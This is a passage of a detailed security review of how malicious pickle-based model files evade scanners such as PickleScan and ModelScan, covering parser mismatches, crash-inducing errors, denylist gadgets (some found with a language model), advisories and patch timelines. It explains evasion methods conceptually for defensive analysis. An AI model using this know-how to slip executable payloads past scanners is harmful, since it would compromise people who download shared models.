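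OSV's *GHSA-mjqp-26hc-grxg* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, recommended that the relaxed reader also skip the checksum test. Within about six months, three reports had each identified a different check that the scanner applied and the loader did not. Matching a loader one check at a time leaves the scanner exposed until someone has found every difference.

A bug in the scanner can also make it read a file differently from the loader. For each STACK_GLOBAL instruction, PickleScan searches the earlier instructions for the callable's two names. According to OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), the search covered one instruction too few. An attacker could arrange a pickle so that PickleScan found only one name, raised an exception and stopped, while Python's pickle machine ran the file normally.

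ModelScan had the same mistake, which also affected Hugging Face's online scanner. PickleScan fixed it by extending the search by one position. VulnCheck's *picklescan*, a later advisory on the same flaw, classifies it as an "Unchecked Error Condition". This description is useful because the counting mistake would not have helped an attacker if the scanner had treated a missing name as suspicious.

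The security firm ReversingLabs wrote about such failures after finding the nullifAI files, malicious models with broken pickles on Hugging Face. Liu and colleagues later searched for them systematically. They listed every place where a scanner or one of its libraries could raise an exception, then tried to build a file that would trigger each one. They counted a file as a bypass only if it still loaded in a machine-learning framework and ran its test command.

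Nine exceptions met this test, and seven of them bypassed all four scanners. Two were in code that PickleScan and ModelScan shared, including the STACK_GLOBAL mistake, and one was in ModelScan alone. The other six came from Python's `zipfile`. Since only two of the nine failed against any scanner, at least four of the six ZIP exceptions must have worked against PickleScan 0.0.26, which was released about a month after the fixes for Sonatype's reports.

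The table lists the five main advisories with the release dates given by piwheels' *picklescan*, an index of the scanner's versions.

| Advisory | PickleScan's wrong assumption | Fixed version | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1944 | PyTorch also rejects an archive with mismatched file names | 0.0.23 | 9 March 2025 |
| CVE-2025-1945 | PyTorch also acts on the flags in a ZIP header | 0.0.23 | 9 March 2025 |
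| GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr | The search for a callable's names covers every earlier instruction | 0.0.27 | 10 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-10155 | The file extension shows which parser to use | 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | PyTorch also rejects a file with a wrong checksum | 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 |

The official severity scores are a poor guide to these flaws. All three let a harmful archive through in much the same way, but Sonatype rated each of its two ZIP findings 5.3 out of 10 (medium), while JFrog rated the checksum flaw 9.3 (critical). Sonatype assumed limited harm and some action by the victim, whereas JFrog assumed severe harm and no action, even though somebody has to load the file. A company that updated its scanner only for critical flaws would have ignored the two Sonatype found.

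### Why a failed scan must not count as a pass

Most of these bypasses made PickleScan report an error rather than call the harmful file clean, so the file got through only if a person or another program treated the error as harmless.

It is easy to mistake a failed scan for a clean one. In the code that Corgea reproduces, PickleScan returned an empty list of findings and a separate error marker when it couldn't read a PyTorch file. A harmless file also produces few or no findings, so a program that counts infected files without checking the marker will get zero in both cases. JFrog's demonstration script avoids this by checking for an error first and, if there is one, stopping before printing that the file appears safe.

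On Hugging Face, a failed scan may leave a file with no label. If users routinely download unlabeled files, an attacker who can crash the scanner does not need a "Safe" label.

A clearer design reports whether the scan finished separately from what it found. The example code on the PyPI page for *modelaudit-picklescan*, a newer scanner taken from ModelAudit, prints a status and a verdict separately. Developers can still ignore the status, but they are less likely to mistake an empty list of findings for a clean result.

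JFrog goes further, advising companies to immediately remove a model and stop distributing it internally if an automated scan fails for any reason. This is reasonable for a company, since a security team can examine the file and release it later. However, someone has to do these reviews, because not every failed scan is caused by an attack.

JFrog demonstrated the checksum flaw with `jina-embeddings-v2-base-en`, a public model from Jina AI that already had a wrong checksum. According to OSV's entry, Hugging Face's scan of the model had ended in an error. A rule that rejected every file whose scan failed would have blocked this model, although nothing in the advisory suggests that it was malicious.

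An error therefore needs its own result, separate from "safe" and "unsafe". JFrog's *XRAY-720938* (2025) recommends that PickleScan warn about the bad checksum and still scan whatever it can reach in the archive. The user then gets a specific warning about any dangerous import the scan finds. Even if it finds none, the scanner should report that the archive is damaged, because the loader may read data that the scanner missed.

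Even a tolerant scanner cannot examine the contents of an encrypted archive without the password. PickleScan 0.0.24 changed the scanner to "degrade gracefully" on password-protected ZIP files, according to the release notes in Safety's *Picklescan*. Avoiding a crash lets a folder scan continue to the remaining files, but it doesn't make the protected file any safer.

### Using the loader's own parser

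The most direct way to make a scanner read files the same way as a loader is to give both the same parser. A scanner that used PyTorch's ZIP reader would ignore the same flags and checksums as PyTorch, without its developers having to discover each difference. It would need to extract the pickle and inspect its instructions without loading it, since loading the file normally would run the payload.

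Shared parsers have considerable practical drawbacks. PickleScan is easy to install almost anywhere because it requires no other packages, according to piwheels. With shared parsers, it would need at least part of PyTorch, and it would also need code from four other frameworks to cover all the routes that Liu and colleagues found. Frameworks also change over time, so a scanner with this year's parser may read a file differently from the older version on a user's machine.

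Sharing a parser with the loader would also expose the scanner to the parser's bugs. The loader's developers may not have designed the parser to withstand thousands of hostile uploads a day, so a hub would have to run it in isolation.

It takes less work to keep separate parsers and look for disagreements before attackers do. Larson recommends differential testing, in which developers run the same inputs through two programs and compare the results. PickleScan's maintainer could do this with PickleScan and PyTorch whenever either one changes. An archive that PyTorch loads and PickleScan rejects would then show up as a failed test. However, testing finds only the disagreements that the test files happen to trigger.

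A scanner can also examine every plausible reading of a file. If an archive contains two files with the same name, it can scan both, and if the format is unclear, it can try several parsers. This is safer because the scanner is less likely to miss something that the loader will run. However, scanning takes longer, and the scanner may flag content that the loader would ignore, adding to the hub's already numerous false alarms.

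### Refusing malformed files

Unlike a standalone scanner, a hub can reject a defective upload. It then does not need to predict how each loader will handle the defect, because nobody can download the file from the hub.

PyPI has tried this with ambiguous ZIP archives. Before changing the rules, its developers measured how many honest publishers the change would affect. Larson reports that they tested the 15,000 most downloaded projects, of which 1,532 did not publish ZIP files. Of the rest, 13,460 had no problems and eight did. Four of those eight had only left a file out of the package's own list of contents.

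After the change, PyPI rejected more uploads as invalid, but without major disruption to popular packages. Larson argues that a central repository is a good place for such rules because many separate teams write the installers, and getting them all to agree takes months. If the repository blocks ambiguous archives, attackers have to turn to private repositories, which usually have fewer users.

The PyPI result is encouraging for model hubs, but they should do their own count before adopting the same rule. At least one well-known model, the Jina AI model, would have failed a strict check. Its publisher could probably have fixed the problem by loading the model and saving it again, which would write a new archive with correct checksums. Older models are harder to fix when their publishers no longer maintain them.

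A refusal rule also has to cover archives that are ambiguous but undamaged. An archive with two files of the same name may satisfy the ZIP format and raise no exception, yet different ZIP readers may extract different contents from it. In the comparison by You and colleagues, the developers of the ZIP reader with the fewest disagreements had deliberately made it reject many sources of ambiguity. According to Larson, they accepted that it would not open every ZIP archive.

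### Limiting the accepted formats

A hub that refuses damaged files can still accept a valid container that the scanner doesn't support. To address this, the hub would need to limit the containers in which it accepts pickles, perhaps to plain pickle files and PyTorch's standard ZIP archives. Any other file that could lead the loader to a pickle would have to be converted to a different format or clearly labeled "not scanned."

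This would probably cause few problems for users of popular models, since Liu and colleagues found no unscannable routes among their 100. It would cause more problems for people who use specialised tools. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, told the researchers that placing PyTorch files inside its own archives was an intentional feature. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo but said it could not close another "without rendering the application unusable".

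Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. Since file extensions are unreliable, the hub would have to identify containers by their contents. It would have to recognise compressed files that might hold a pickle without rejecting harmless ones, such as datasets. A label is more practical than a ban because a mistaken label does not prevent anyone from sharing a legitimate file.

For a public hub, rejecting ambiguous archives and labelling unsupported containers seems a better use of effort than trying to reproduce every loader's behaviour. The hub can state these rules in advance, and a publisher who breaks one by accident can usually save the model in another form. Makers of standalone scanners cannot set rules for uploads, so they have more reason to match the loader closely. A company that uses such a scanner can still block every file whose scan did not finish.

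## Dangerous functions missing from the scanner's list

A scanner that opens the right container and reads every instruction can list the callables that a pickle imports, but it must still decide which are dangerous. Most scanners use a denylist, so an attacker who finds a harmful function that isn't on the list can use an ordinary pickle instead of a damaged archive or unusual format.

### How a harmless function becomes a gadget

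Only a few of Python's functions run code or operating system commands directly, and scanner developers have long known about them. But other programmers use those functions inside their own libraries. Suppose a statistics library has a function called `apply_formula`, which takes a formula as text, such as "height / 2", and passes it to `eval` to work out the answer. The library's users have no reason to distrust formulas they typed themselves, but a pickle can also call `apply_formula`, with any Python expression in place of the formula.

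The scanner then finds one import, from a reputable library. The name `eval` appears nowhere in the file because the call to `eval` is in the library code installed on the victim's machine. Security researchers call such a function a gadget, meaning ordinary library code that an attacker can use to do what a denylisted function does.

Liu and colleagues, who also searched for gadgets in their study of unscanned containers, counted a library function as a gadget only if its caller controls the text that reaches a dangerous function such as `eval`. A function that only evaluates a fixed expression from its own source code is no use to an attacker. They also counted functions that read files, write files or open network connections, since an attacker can steal data by reading a file and sending its contents over the network.

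Some gadgets do no harm by themselves but help a pickle call other functions. Many useful functions are methods, which belong to a class, and a pickle may have to fetch a method from an object before calling it. Pickles usually do this with `getattr`, which scanners treat as dangerous. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for "helper gadgets", library functions that also fetch an attribute by name but aren't on any scanner's list.

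A function on the list can also evade the scanner under another name. When one Python module imports another, the second module's functions can also be reached through the first, so each has at least two names. A denylist that includes every dangerous function may still not include every name for each one. Kellas and colleagues built a test pickle that reached a denylisted command-running function through a module that ModelScan allowed, and ModelScan did not flag the file. They reported this to the scanner's developers.

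### Checkmarx's review of PickleScan

In 2024 Checkmarx researchers read PickleScan's source code and judged its denylist very incomplete. They soon found a gadget in `bdb`, a debugger that comes with Python. Debuggers run code so that programmers can watch what it does, and one method in `bdb` is equivalent to `exec`.

The researchers' first test file still set off a warning. They had saved it in an older version of the pickle format, which could not refer directly to a method inside a class, so Python had added a `getattr` call to fetch the method. PickleScan reported that call as dangerous. When the researchers saved the file in a newer version of the format, which can refer to the method directly, the `getattr` call and the warning both disappeared.

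PickleScan's maintainer quickly added `bdb` to the denylist, along with a second debugger and a module for file operations, and Hugging Face soon deployed the update. Checkmarx then found another gadget, this time in `asyncio`, the part of Python's standard library that runs several tasks at once, and the maintainer added that too. The researchers chose a third gadget, from PyTorch, to show that a list covering all of Python's standard library would still miss functions in packages that almost every victim has.

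Each correction covered what the researchers had reported and perhaps a few similar modules. This is a reasonable way to maintain a list, but the list grows only as fast as outsiders report omissions.

### A package installer and a submodule

Two later flaws have official advisories and fixes. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1716* reports that before version 0.0.21, PickleScan's denylist did not include pip, the standard program for installing Python packages. A pickle could call pip to install a package from PyPI or GitHub. Installing a package can run its author's code, so the attacker could put the payload in the package and only the install instruction in the model file.

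Pip is not malicious, which may be why PickleScan's denylist originally omitted it. Denylist maintainers have to consider how an attacker could use a function as well as its intended purpose. PickleScan 0.0.21 added all of pip to the list. Version 0.0.22 added more entries, and Sonatype recommended that users install at least that version.

The omission falls under CWE-184, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". *CVE-2025-1716* (2025), the record of the flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 5.3 out of 10 (medium) under the newest version of the standard scoring system and 9.8 (critical) under the previous one.

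The second case involved `asyncio`, a module that can start other programs and was already on PickleScan's denylist after Checkmarx's report. Python divides large modules into submodules with dotted names, such as `asyncio.unix_events`. JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025) explains that PickleScan looked for an exact match between the imported module's name and an entry on the list. The entry for `asyncio` therefore did not apply to its submodules, and a function in one of them could run an operating system command.

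PickleScan flagged the import, but only as "suspicious" when it should have been "dangerous". JFrog reported the flaw in June 2025, and the maintainer fixed it that September in version 0.0.31. The US government's record of the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2025-10157 Detail*, lists every earlier version as vulnerable.

This flaw was more useful for defenders to find than a missing name. Adding pip closed one gap, but a scanner that treats every submodule like its parent closes the submodule gap for every module on the list, including for submodules that have not been written yet. This fix does not solve the problem that Kellas and colleagues demonstrated, because the name in that case begins with a module that the scanner allows.

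### Whether a denylist could ever be complete

Trail of Bits objects to denylists because a complete one would have to cover virtually every Python library. PyPI holds a huge number of packages, and anyone can publish another. Libraries also change constantly, and a new release can add a gadget or turn a harmless function into one, for instance by passing an option to `eval` that the old version ignored. The scanner's developers have to notice the change before they can list the function.

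Trail of Bits supported the argument by uploading a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face. The file used an import, which the company declined to name, that let an attacker load a different model from the internet in place of the expected one. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. JFrog found a similar public model that Hugging Face had marked safe, but loading it made a popular library download and load a second, malicious model. The function that did this has legitimate uses and an innocent name, and whether a call to it is harmful depends on which model it fetches.

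Nobody knows how to write a denylist that includes every dangerous function and still allows ordinary models. Listing every function on a computer would make the denylist complete for that computer, but the scanner would then flag every PyTorch model. A more selective list would require judging correctly whether each function is dangerous, and a basic result of computer science shows that no program can do this for all possible functions.

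One could reasonably reply that a denylist need only cover the libraries that victims have installed, since a gadget in a missing library only causes an error. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's machine, so they searched only Python's standard library and packages that AI developers are very likely to have. For example, installing PyTorch also installs NumPy and SymPy, a package for symbolic mathematics. A scanner's developers can audit the same few libraries.

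JFrog also argues that a denylist well maintained by a dedicated research team strikes the right balance, because very strict allowlists delay projects and tempt developers to switch off the check. JFrog sells a scanner backed by such a team, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the problem it describes is real, and allowlists reject many legitimate models.

A denylist has far fewer functions to cover if it only needs those in packages the victim has installed, but the set of installed packages can change. The pip flaw let a pickle install whatever the attacker wanted while the model was loading. Liu and colleagues dismiss attacks that rely on the attacker's own packages, reasoning that a single model file cannot get them installed beforehand. That reasoning holds only if the denylist already covers every function that can install or download code.

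Attackers can also target people who have a particular library by choosing a model that requires it. Nearly everyone who loads a flair model has flair installed, even if few Python users do overall, and model pages often list what to install. A company that uses six libraries could keep a denylist for those six, but a model hub's list has to cover far more because its users rely on many different libraries.

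Even the small set of libraries turns out to contain a lot of gadgets.

### A search for gadgets with a language model

Liu and colleagues searched Python 3.10's standard library and recent versions of NumPy, SymPy and the data-table package Pandas. These contain tens of thousands of functions, too many to check by hand, so the researchers automated most of the work. They first discarded functions that could not be gadgets, then asked a language model to prove that the rest were.

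The first stage began with 1,785 functions whose code mentions a dangerous operation, such as calling `eval`, opening a file or running a command. The researchers' tool then traced how data moves through each function. For example, if one line sets `b` from `a` and a later line passes `b` to `eval`, whoever controls `a` controls what `eval` receives. The tool kept a function only if the caller's input could reach the important arguments of the dangerous operation.

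| Code searched | Functions that mention a dangerous operation | Left after tracing the data | Gadgets eventually found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard library | 660 | 229 | 78 |
| NumPy | 521 | 148 | 34 |
| SymPy | 293 | 40 | 15 |
| Pandas | 311 | 30 | 8 |

This cut the candidates by 78.4% on average across the four collections. (The final column adds up to 135 instead of 133 because the researchers counted a few gadgets under two kinds of harm.)

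To check the filter, the researchers examined 150 of the functions it kept and confirmed that the caller's data reached the dangerous operation in every case. They also examined 150 functions it had discarded and found eight (5.33%) that an attacker might be able to use. If the same rate holds for all 1,338 discarded functions, the filter removed about 70 possible gadgets. The tool looked at one function at a time, so it missed cases where one method stores the attacker's text in an object and another method uses it later.

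In the second stage, DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, received the source code of each remaining function and the path that data took through it. It then tried to write a short test program that produced a harmful effect by calling the function. The system rejected programs that directly called any denylisted function other than `getattr`. It ran the others and checked whether the intended effect had occurred. If a program failed, the language model received the error message and tried again.

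The model produced 108 test programs that passed this automatic check, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 104 worked. Four of the 104 used helper gadgets. The system then replaced every `getattr` call in the other 100 with one of the four helpers, and all 100 still worked.

The researchers found the remaining gadgets themselves. They recovered 16 from the language model's failed attempts, where the data followed a complicated path or the function needed specialised input. They found 13 more by thinking of dangerous operations they had not told the tool to look for. That brought the total to 133, of which 68 could run arbitrary code.

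More than half of the gadgets came from Python's standard library, which everyone who can load a pickle has. A scanner's list would therefore have to include these gadgets even if it covered only what victims have installed. Such a list would be finite, but in 2025 the developers of the main scanners were far from completing one.

### How many gadgets the scanners missed

Liu and colleagues put each gadget in a plain pickle file, which all four of the scanners they tested could read, so the container could not have caused a miss. Protect AI's online scanner did best, missing 89% of the gadgets. PickleScan and Hugging Face's scan each missed 98%, and ModelScan missed all of them.

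The figures near 100% are not very surprising, because the researchers counted a function as an attack gadget only if it was missing from the scanner's denylist, and the open-source scanners' lists are public. Protect AI's result is more informative because its rules were not public. The company had a paid research team and a bounty programme, but its rules covered roughly one in nine of the gadgets that a single academic project found.

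Liu and colleagues counted a file as a bypass even if PickleScan marked its import "suspicious", because that mark leaves the user to decide whether the file is safe, and the user probably cannot tell. Many of the gadgets have ordinary names that don't show what they can do.

Qin and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have counted "suspicious" warnings as detections, since they credit PickleScan with detecting two attacks in which it flagged only an import it did not know. On that basis, it missed none of the malicious files it managed to scan, out of 92 in their collection, but it also flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. PickleScan therefore catches nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on whether anybody acts on its "suspicious" warnings. A company that blocks suspicious files is much better protected than the bypass rates imply, but it has many more legitimate models to review.

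### What cheaper searching does for each side

Before this work, people found gadgets by reading library code and working out what could be abused, as the Checkmarx researchers did with the debugger. An attacker can now start from a few hundred candidates and use a language model for most of the reading. DeepSeek-V3 dates from late 2024, so newer models could probably handle some of the 16 cases that needed human help.

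Testing whether a hub's scanners miss a function takes almost no effort. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which presents a detector that monitors what models do when they run, lists at least eight pickle files from one Hugging Face account. Each repository's name describes it as a scanner bypass and gives a different library function. The detector found the files about a day after they appeared, when Hugging Face's scan had flagged none of them and nobody had downloaded them. The obvious names suggest that a researcher or bounty hunter was testing functions one by one, but a criminal could run the same tests under less conspicuous names.

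Defenders can run the same search, and Liu and colleagues have published their code. Scanner developers could repeat it with each new release of Python or NumPy and list the gadgets before most attackers have looked. Protect AI blocked all of the gadgets that Liu's team reported. In a later test by Pradhan and colleagues, six of eight scanners caught a sample file from the project.

Attackers still have the easier job, because they need only one unlisted gadget, while defenders have to find almost all of them. The published tool's filter probably discards about 70 possible gadgets, and an attacker who writes a slightly different filter may find some of them. Defenders have the advantage that adding a function to a shared denylist makes it useless to every attacker who had found it, while an attacker's discovery usually helps only that attacker.

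The search probably helps defenders who use it regularly and harms those who don't. It removes the easy gadgets, which careless attackers use, but defenders can't tell from it when they have finished.

### Why more names mean more false alarms

Defenders who are unsure about a function could add it to the denylist. This causes false alarms only when harmless models call the function, which is probably rare for most gadgets. Liu and colleagues checked the imports of 100 popular models and found only four that used functions on neither of the hub's lists. None of those functions could do harm, so adding all 133 gadgets to the denylist would have raised no new alarms on the 100 models.

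Listing whole modules is riskier because it can flag harmless files. It works for pip and `asyncio`, which a model has little reason to import, but it would not work for NumPy, because harmless pickles constantly use its functions to rebuild arrays. Developers have to find and list NumPy's dangerous functions one at a time, and each new release may contain more.

The worst case is `getattr`, because attackers and ordinary models both use it. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports a search of 705,991 Hugging Face models for risky functions. The search found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle files, compared with 78 for all the other pickle functions in the paper's main results combined, including `exec` and `eval`. The researchers checked what the models passed to `getattr` and found no malicious use, so a scanner that flagged the function would have produced thousands of warnings on that collection,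 all of them false.

Scanners still raise false alarms. Hugging Face had marked 21 pickle files "unsafe" among the recent, popular models that Qin and colleagues studied. All 21 were harmless, but PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling each flagged every one. Most were versions of YOLO, a widely used family of models for finding objects in images, which use `getattr` in the same way as JFrog's harmless example. Another model used it to look up a training setting by name.

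Publishers may not know how to dispute such a warning. When one asked in the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, another user could only point to Hugging Face's documentation and suggest contacting the company.

Removing `getattr` from the list would let attackers use it freely, but keeping it there gives less protection than the number of warnings suggests. Liu and colleagues found four helper gadgets that do the same job as `getattr`, and none of the four scanners caught any of them. At the time, the entry stopped attackers who used `getattr` itself but not those who had looked for a substitute, and it also triggered warnings for users of YOLO models.

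A shorter denylist raises fewer false alarms but misses more malicious files. In tests by Qin and colleagues, ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of the harmless files it could scan, far fewer than PickleScan, but it passed 8.4% of the malicious ones. Adding or removing names can trade one kind of error for the other, but it can't help a scanner distinguish a harmless file from a malicious one that calls the same function.

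To tell harmless uses of the function from malicious ones, the scanner has to look at how the pickle uses it. Pickles routinely fetch a method called `forward` from part of an image model, but not a command-running function from the operating system module. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that records such details without carrying out the dangerous steps and gives them to a language model to judge. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones. With a small OpenAI model in the same role, the scanner missed 24 malicious files.

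Liu and colleagues also recommend that scanners inspect function arguments, since many attacks contain openly malicious ones. This could help catch attacks that use unlisted gadgets. For example, a scanner without `apply_formula` on its list can still flag a call whose "formula" is a command to download a program.

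## How bypasses are reported and patched

Outside researchers, including security companies such as Sonatype and JFrog and several academic teams, found many of the flaws in PickleScan. The scanner's maintainer can't fix such a flaw until the finder reports it. The fix then has to reach everyone who relies on the scanner, including model hubs and the people who download from them.

### From private report to public notice

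A researcher who finds a bypass in PickleScan can report it privately through the security page of the project's GitHub repository, as Liu and colleagues did. The maintainer reproduces the problem, then adds a name to the denylist or changes the code that reads files. Once a new version is on PyPI, the maintainer publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and names the fixed version.

GitHub gives each advisory an ID that starts with GHSA. Other organisations copy advisories into their own databases, and many companies use programs that check their installed software against those databases. A flaw may also get a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

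These steps can be months apart. PickleScan 0.0.26, released on 7 April 2025, contained the counting mistake that could stop the search for a callable's names. The maintainer fixed it in version 0.0.27, released on 10 August, and the advisory followed two days later. The CVE record appeared on 17 June 2026, ten months after the fix, according to *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan*, a stack.watch page that tracks published flaws in the scanner.

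The same mistake affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner, but GitLab's copy of the advisory lists a fixed version only for PickleScan. ModelScan users who read it would learn about the flaw but not which version to install, and people downloading from Hugging Face could not tell whether the hub had updated its scanner.

### Who is at risk in the meantime

Before anyone reports a bypass, everyone who relies on the scanner is at risk, but only from attackers who have found the bypass themselves. Publishing a fix can reveal it to other attackers. PickleScan is open source, so attackers can read a new denylist entry as soon as it is in the repository and use the dangerous function it names against anyone with an older version.

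In December 2025, for example, a single code change covered at least two missing functions, which have separate advisories, GitLab's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) and GitLab's *GHSA-r8g5-cgf2-4m4m* (2025). The release came out on 26 December, during a holiday week, and the advisories followed on 29 December. An attacker watching the repository had at least three days' head start on a company waiting for the advisories.

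People who run PickleScan themselves can update it, but Hugging Face's users depend on the hub to do so. The hub updated its copy soon after Checkmarx's report in 2024, but the later advisories give no dates for the hub's updates.

A hub with an up-to-date scanner may still display old results. If it scans a file only when somebody uploads or changes it, a malicious model that passed last year will keep its "Safe" label until the hub scans it again. The work needed to update old results depends on what was fixed in the scanner. Hugging Face already shows the imports it found in each pickle, so after adding a name to the denylist, it could search those imports without opening any files. After a fix to the code that reads files, the hub would need to rescan the files themselves, because the earlier scan may have missed the imports.

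Rescanning every model on Hugging Face would still be practical. Ali and Case report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that PickleScan took an average of 3.26 seconds per model in timing tests. Hugging Face has over 2.5 million models, according to Pradhan and colleagues. At that speed, one computer could scan them all in about 94 days and a hundred computers in about one day, not counting the time to download the files. Fewer models would actually need scanning, since many contain no pickle data.

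### PickleScan's releases since early 2025

PickleScan had 20 releases in its first 29 months, up to February 2025. The next 20 took just over a year, according to the dates on piwheels. The table groups those later releases and lists the main flaws they fixed.

| Released | Versions | Main fixes | CVE records published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February to 9 March 2025 | 0.0.21 to 0.0.24 | Sonatype's four flaws: a missing module and three problems with choosing or opening files | February and March 2025 |
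| 6 and 7 April 2025 | 0.0.25 and 0.0.26 | At least one missing function | June 2026 |
| 10 to 26 August 2025 | 0.0.27 to 0.0.30 | The counting mistake, then a series of missing functions | June 2026 |
| 8 September 2025 | 0.0.31 | JFrog's three flaws: file extensions, checksums and submodules | September 2025 |
| 14 November to 27 December 2025 | 0.0.32 to 0.0.34 | More missing functions and modules | June 2026 |
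| 7 January to 16 February 2026 | 0.0.35 to 1.0.3 | Functions that read or create files, a disguised call to `eval`, and a flaw in the check of PyTorch files | June 2026 |
| 2 March 2026 | 1.0.4 | At least seven missing modules, and a function that can fetch any other function by name | June 2026 |

Version 1.0.4 was still the newest on PyPI in June 2026. One of the flaws it fixed has a severity score of 10 out of 10 in GitLab's database.

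GitHub advisories from August 2025 on came out quickly. GitLab's *GHSA-4r9r-ch6f-vxmx* (2025), on a missing PyTorch function, has the same date as the release that fixed it, and the advisories for December and March followed within three days. CVE numbers took much longer. One flaw the maintainer fixed in April 2025 got its number more than 14 months later, so a company whose software checks relied only on CVE records would have had no warning about it until then.

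The late numbers also distort the yearly totals, making PickleScan appear to be getting worse. The stack.watch page lists seven flaws for 2025 and 15 for 2026, but the maintainer had already fixed nine of the 15 in 2025. Sorted by the date of the fix, 16 flaws belong to 2025 and six to 2026.

Low totals can also mislead, because they leave out flaws that nobody has published yet. In January 2026, Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities*, a page from a company that sells security tools, listed 27 known flaws for version 0.0.20 and none for the new version, 1.0.0. By June, stack.watch listed five flaws that affected version 1.0.0.

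### Counting the flaws by cause

Nobody has an exact count of PickleScan's flaws. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 39 advisories for it in November 2025. By September 2026, RadicalNotion.AI's *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* listed 58 CVE records. Advisories also don't match flaws one to one. GitLab's *GHSA-93mv-x874-956g* (2025) duplicates another advisory, and OSV's *CVE-2026-56315* covers at least seven modules.

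The 22 records on stack.watch include enough detail to sort them by cause:

| Cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Missing name: the denylist did not include a dangerous function or module | 13 |
| Name matching: the denylist included it, but the scanner did not recognise the reference | 2 |
| File reading: the scanner relied on a misleading file extension | 2 |
| Error handling: unexpected data stopped the scan or made it fail | 5 |

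The boundary between the last two is blurred, because a scanner that misreads a file often ends up with an error.

Missing names probably outnumber other flaws by even more in the full set, since most of the other advisories from August and December 2025 seem to be of that kind. They are easier to find because a researcher can look for functions that aren't on PickleScan's list without studying how ZIP archives work. They also produce more advisories, since each function can get its own, whereas the submodule fix closed a gap in every listed module and counts only once.

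The number of advisories for a scanner partly measures how easy it is to report a flaw. PickleScan has 39, more than the 28 for Pillow, a very widely used image library, but this doesn't make it an unusually bad scanner. A commercial scanner with secret rules may have as many gaps and no public advisories.

### How long a fix takes

Few reporters publish the date of their first private message, so only some of the flaws allow an estimate.

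Sonatype reported four flaws, and the releases that fixed them came out over 11 days. It thanked the maintainer for working "promptly and diligently". The CVE record for the file-extension flaw appeared on 3 March 2025, three days before the version that fixed it.

The fix for the missing modules of March 2026 came out at most two weeks after the report. The report in GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) describes version 1.0.3 as the latest, so it was written no earlier than that version's release on 16 February. The fix came out on 2 March.

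In the summer of 2025, JFrog waited longer, between ten and fourteen weeks, for the submodule fix. No release came out between 7 April and 10 August.

The slowest fix was for a bypass that was already public. In their August 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues listed an error that a file could trigger in PickleScan's check of PyTorch files, along with the lines of code responsible. A CVE record for what appears to be the same flaw lists 1.0.3 as the fixed version. If it is the same flaw, the bypass was public for more than five months before it was fixed.

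Adding a denylist entry seems to be quicker than changing the code that reads files, perhaps because an entry may be a single line, while a code change can break scans of ordinary models.

### Protect AI's bounty for model files

Protect AI runs a bounty programme on its website, Huntr, that pays people who report flaws in model files. The person reporting a flaw builds a model file that demonstrates it and uploads the file to Hugging Face, with access limited to the scanning services so nobody else can download it. Liu's team used harmless commands in its test files, such as one that lists the contents of a folder.

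The programme was slow to review the team's reports. By August 2025, Protect AI had paid Liu and colleagues $6,000 and had more than 40 of their reports outstanding. The team wrote in the final version of their paper, which appeared a year later, that Protect AI had resolved all the reports and paid $12,000 in total. Unless the team submitted others in the meantime, the outstanding reports earned less than $150 each on average, and some may have earned nothing.

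That is not much for a working bypass, although a team with an automated search can produce them with little effort. Someone who finds gaps by reading library code would have less reason to take part.

The bounty led to fixes, and Protect AI accepted that blocking the reported gadgets outright might cause some false positives. But such a programme first benefits the company that pays for it. Other scanners benefit only if the finder also reports to them or the company shares the findings. Liu and colleagues reported to PickleScan separately. When they wrote the final version of their paper, Protect AI had dealt with all their reports, while PickleScan's maintainer was still working on the fixes.

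### How framework developers answered

Liu's team also wrote to the developers of the frameworks whose loaders could load a pickle through an unusual route. The Keras team removed one route, while TorchServe's developers said theirs was intentional.

NVIDIA closed one of two reported routes in NeMo by restricting which classes a Joblib file could load. It agreed that the other was valid but could not close it without breaking the application, so it recorded the problem in a register of risks accepted by management, for review after a year. The August 2025 preprint already described this decision, so the review was due by August 2026 at the latest.

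These answers reflect a disagreement about who is responsible. TorchServe loads the file as its developers intended, and a harmful pickle would be just as harmful without the extra archive, so in their view the scanner is at fault for not checking inside the archive. But scanner developers then have to support every container that any framework accepts, including rarely used ones. NVIDIA's answer is harder to defend because the company agreed that the problem was real but left its users exposed to it. That may still have been better for those users in the short term if the alternative was a toolkit that couldn't open their models.

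### Whether patches last

Two groups have since tried published bypasses on newer versions of the scanners.

Pradhan and colleagues (July 2026) tested scanners on 57 of the files from Liu's project, each of which runs code through a gadget. PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none. PickleScan had missed 96% of the gadgets that could run code in the original test, and it still missed 88% of these files nearly a year after the preprint. Pradhan's team seems to have counted only PickleScan's "dangerous" verdict, so a user who also acts on "suspicious" warnings would catch more.

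Detection rates were much higher in Ali and Case's paper (November 2026), where PickleScan 1.0.4 caught 11 of 15 function variants and ModelScan 0.8.8 caught seven. But the 15 include `os.system`, `eval`, `exec` and other well-known functions that scanners have listed for years. Both scanners caught all five variants that call such functions directly. Of the other ten, PickleScan caught six and ModelScan two.

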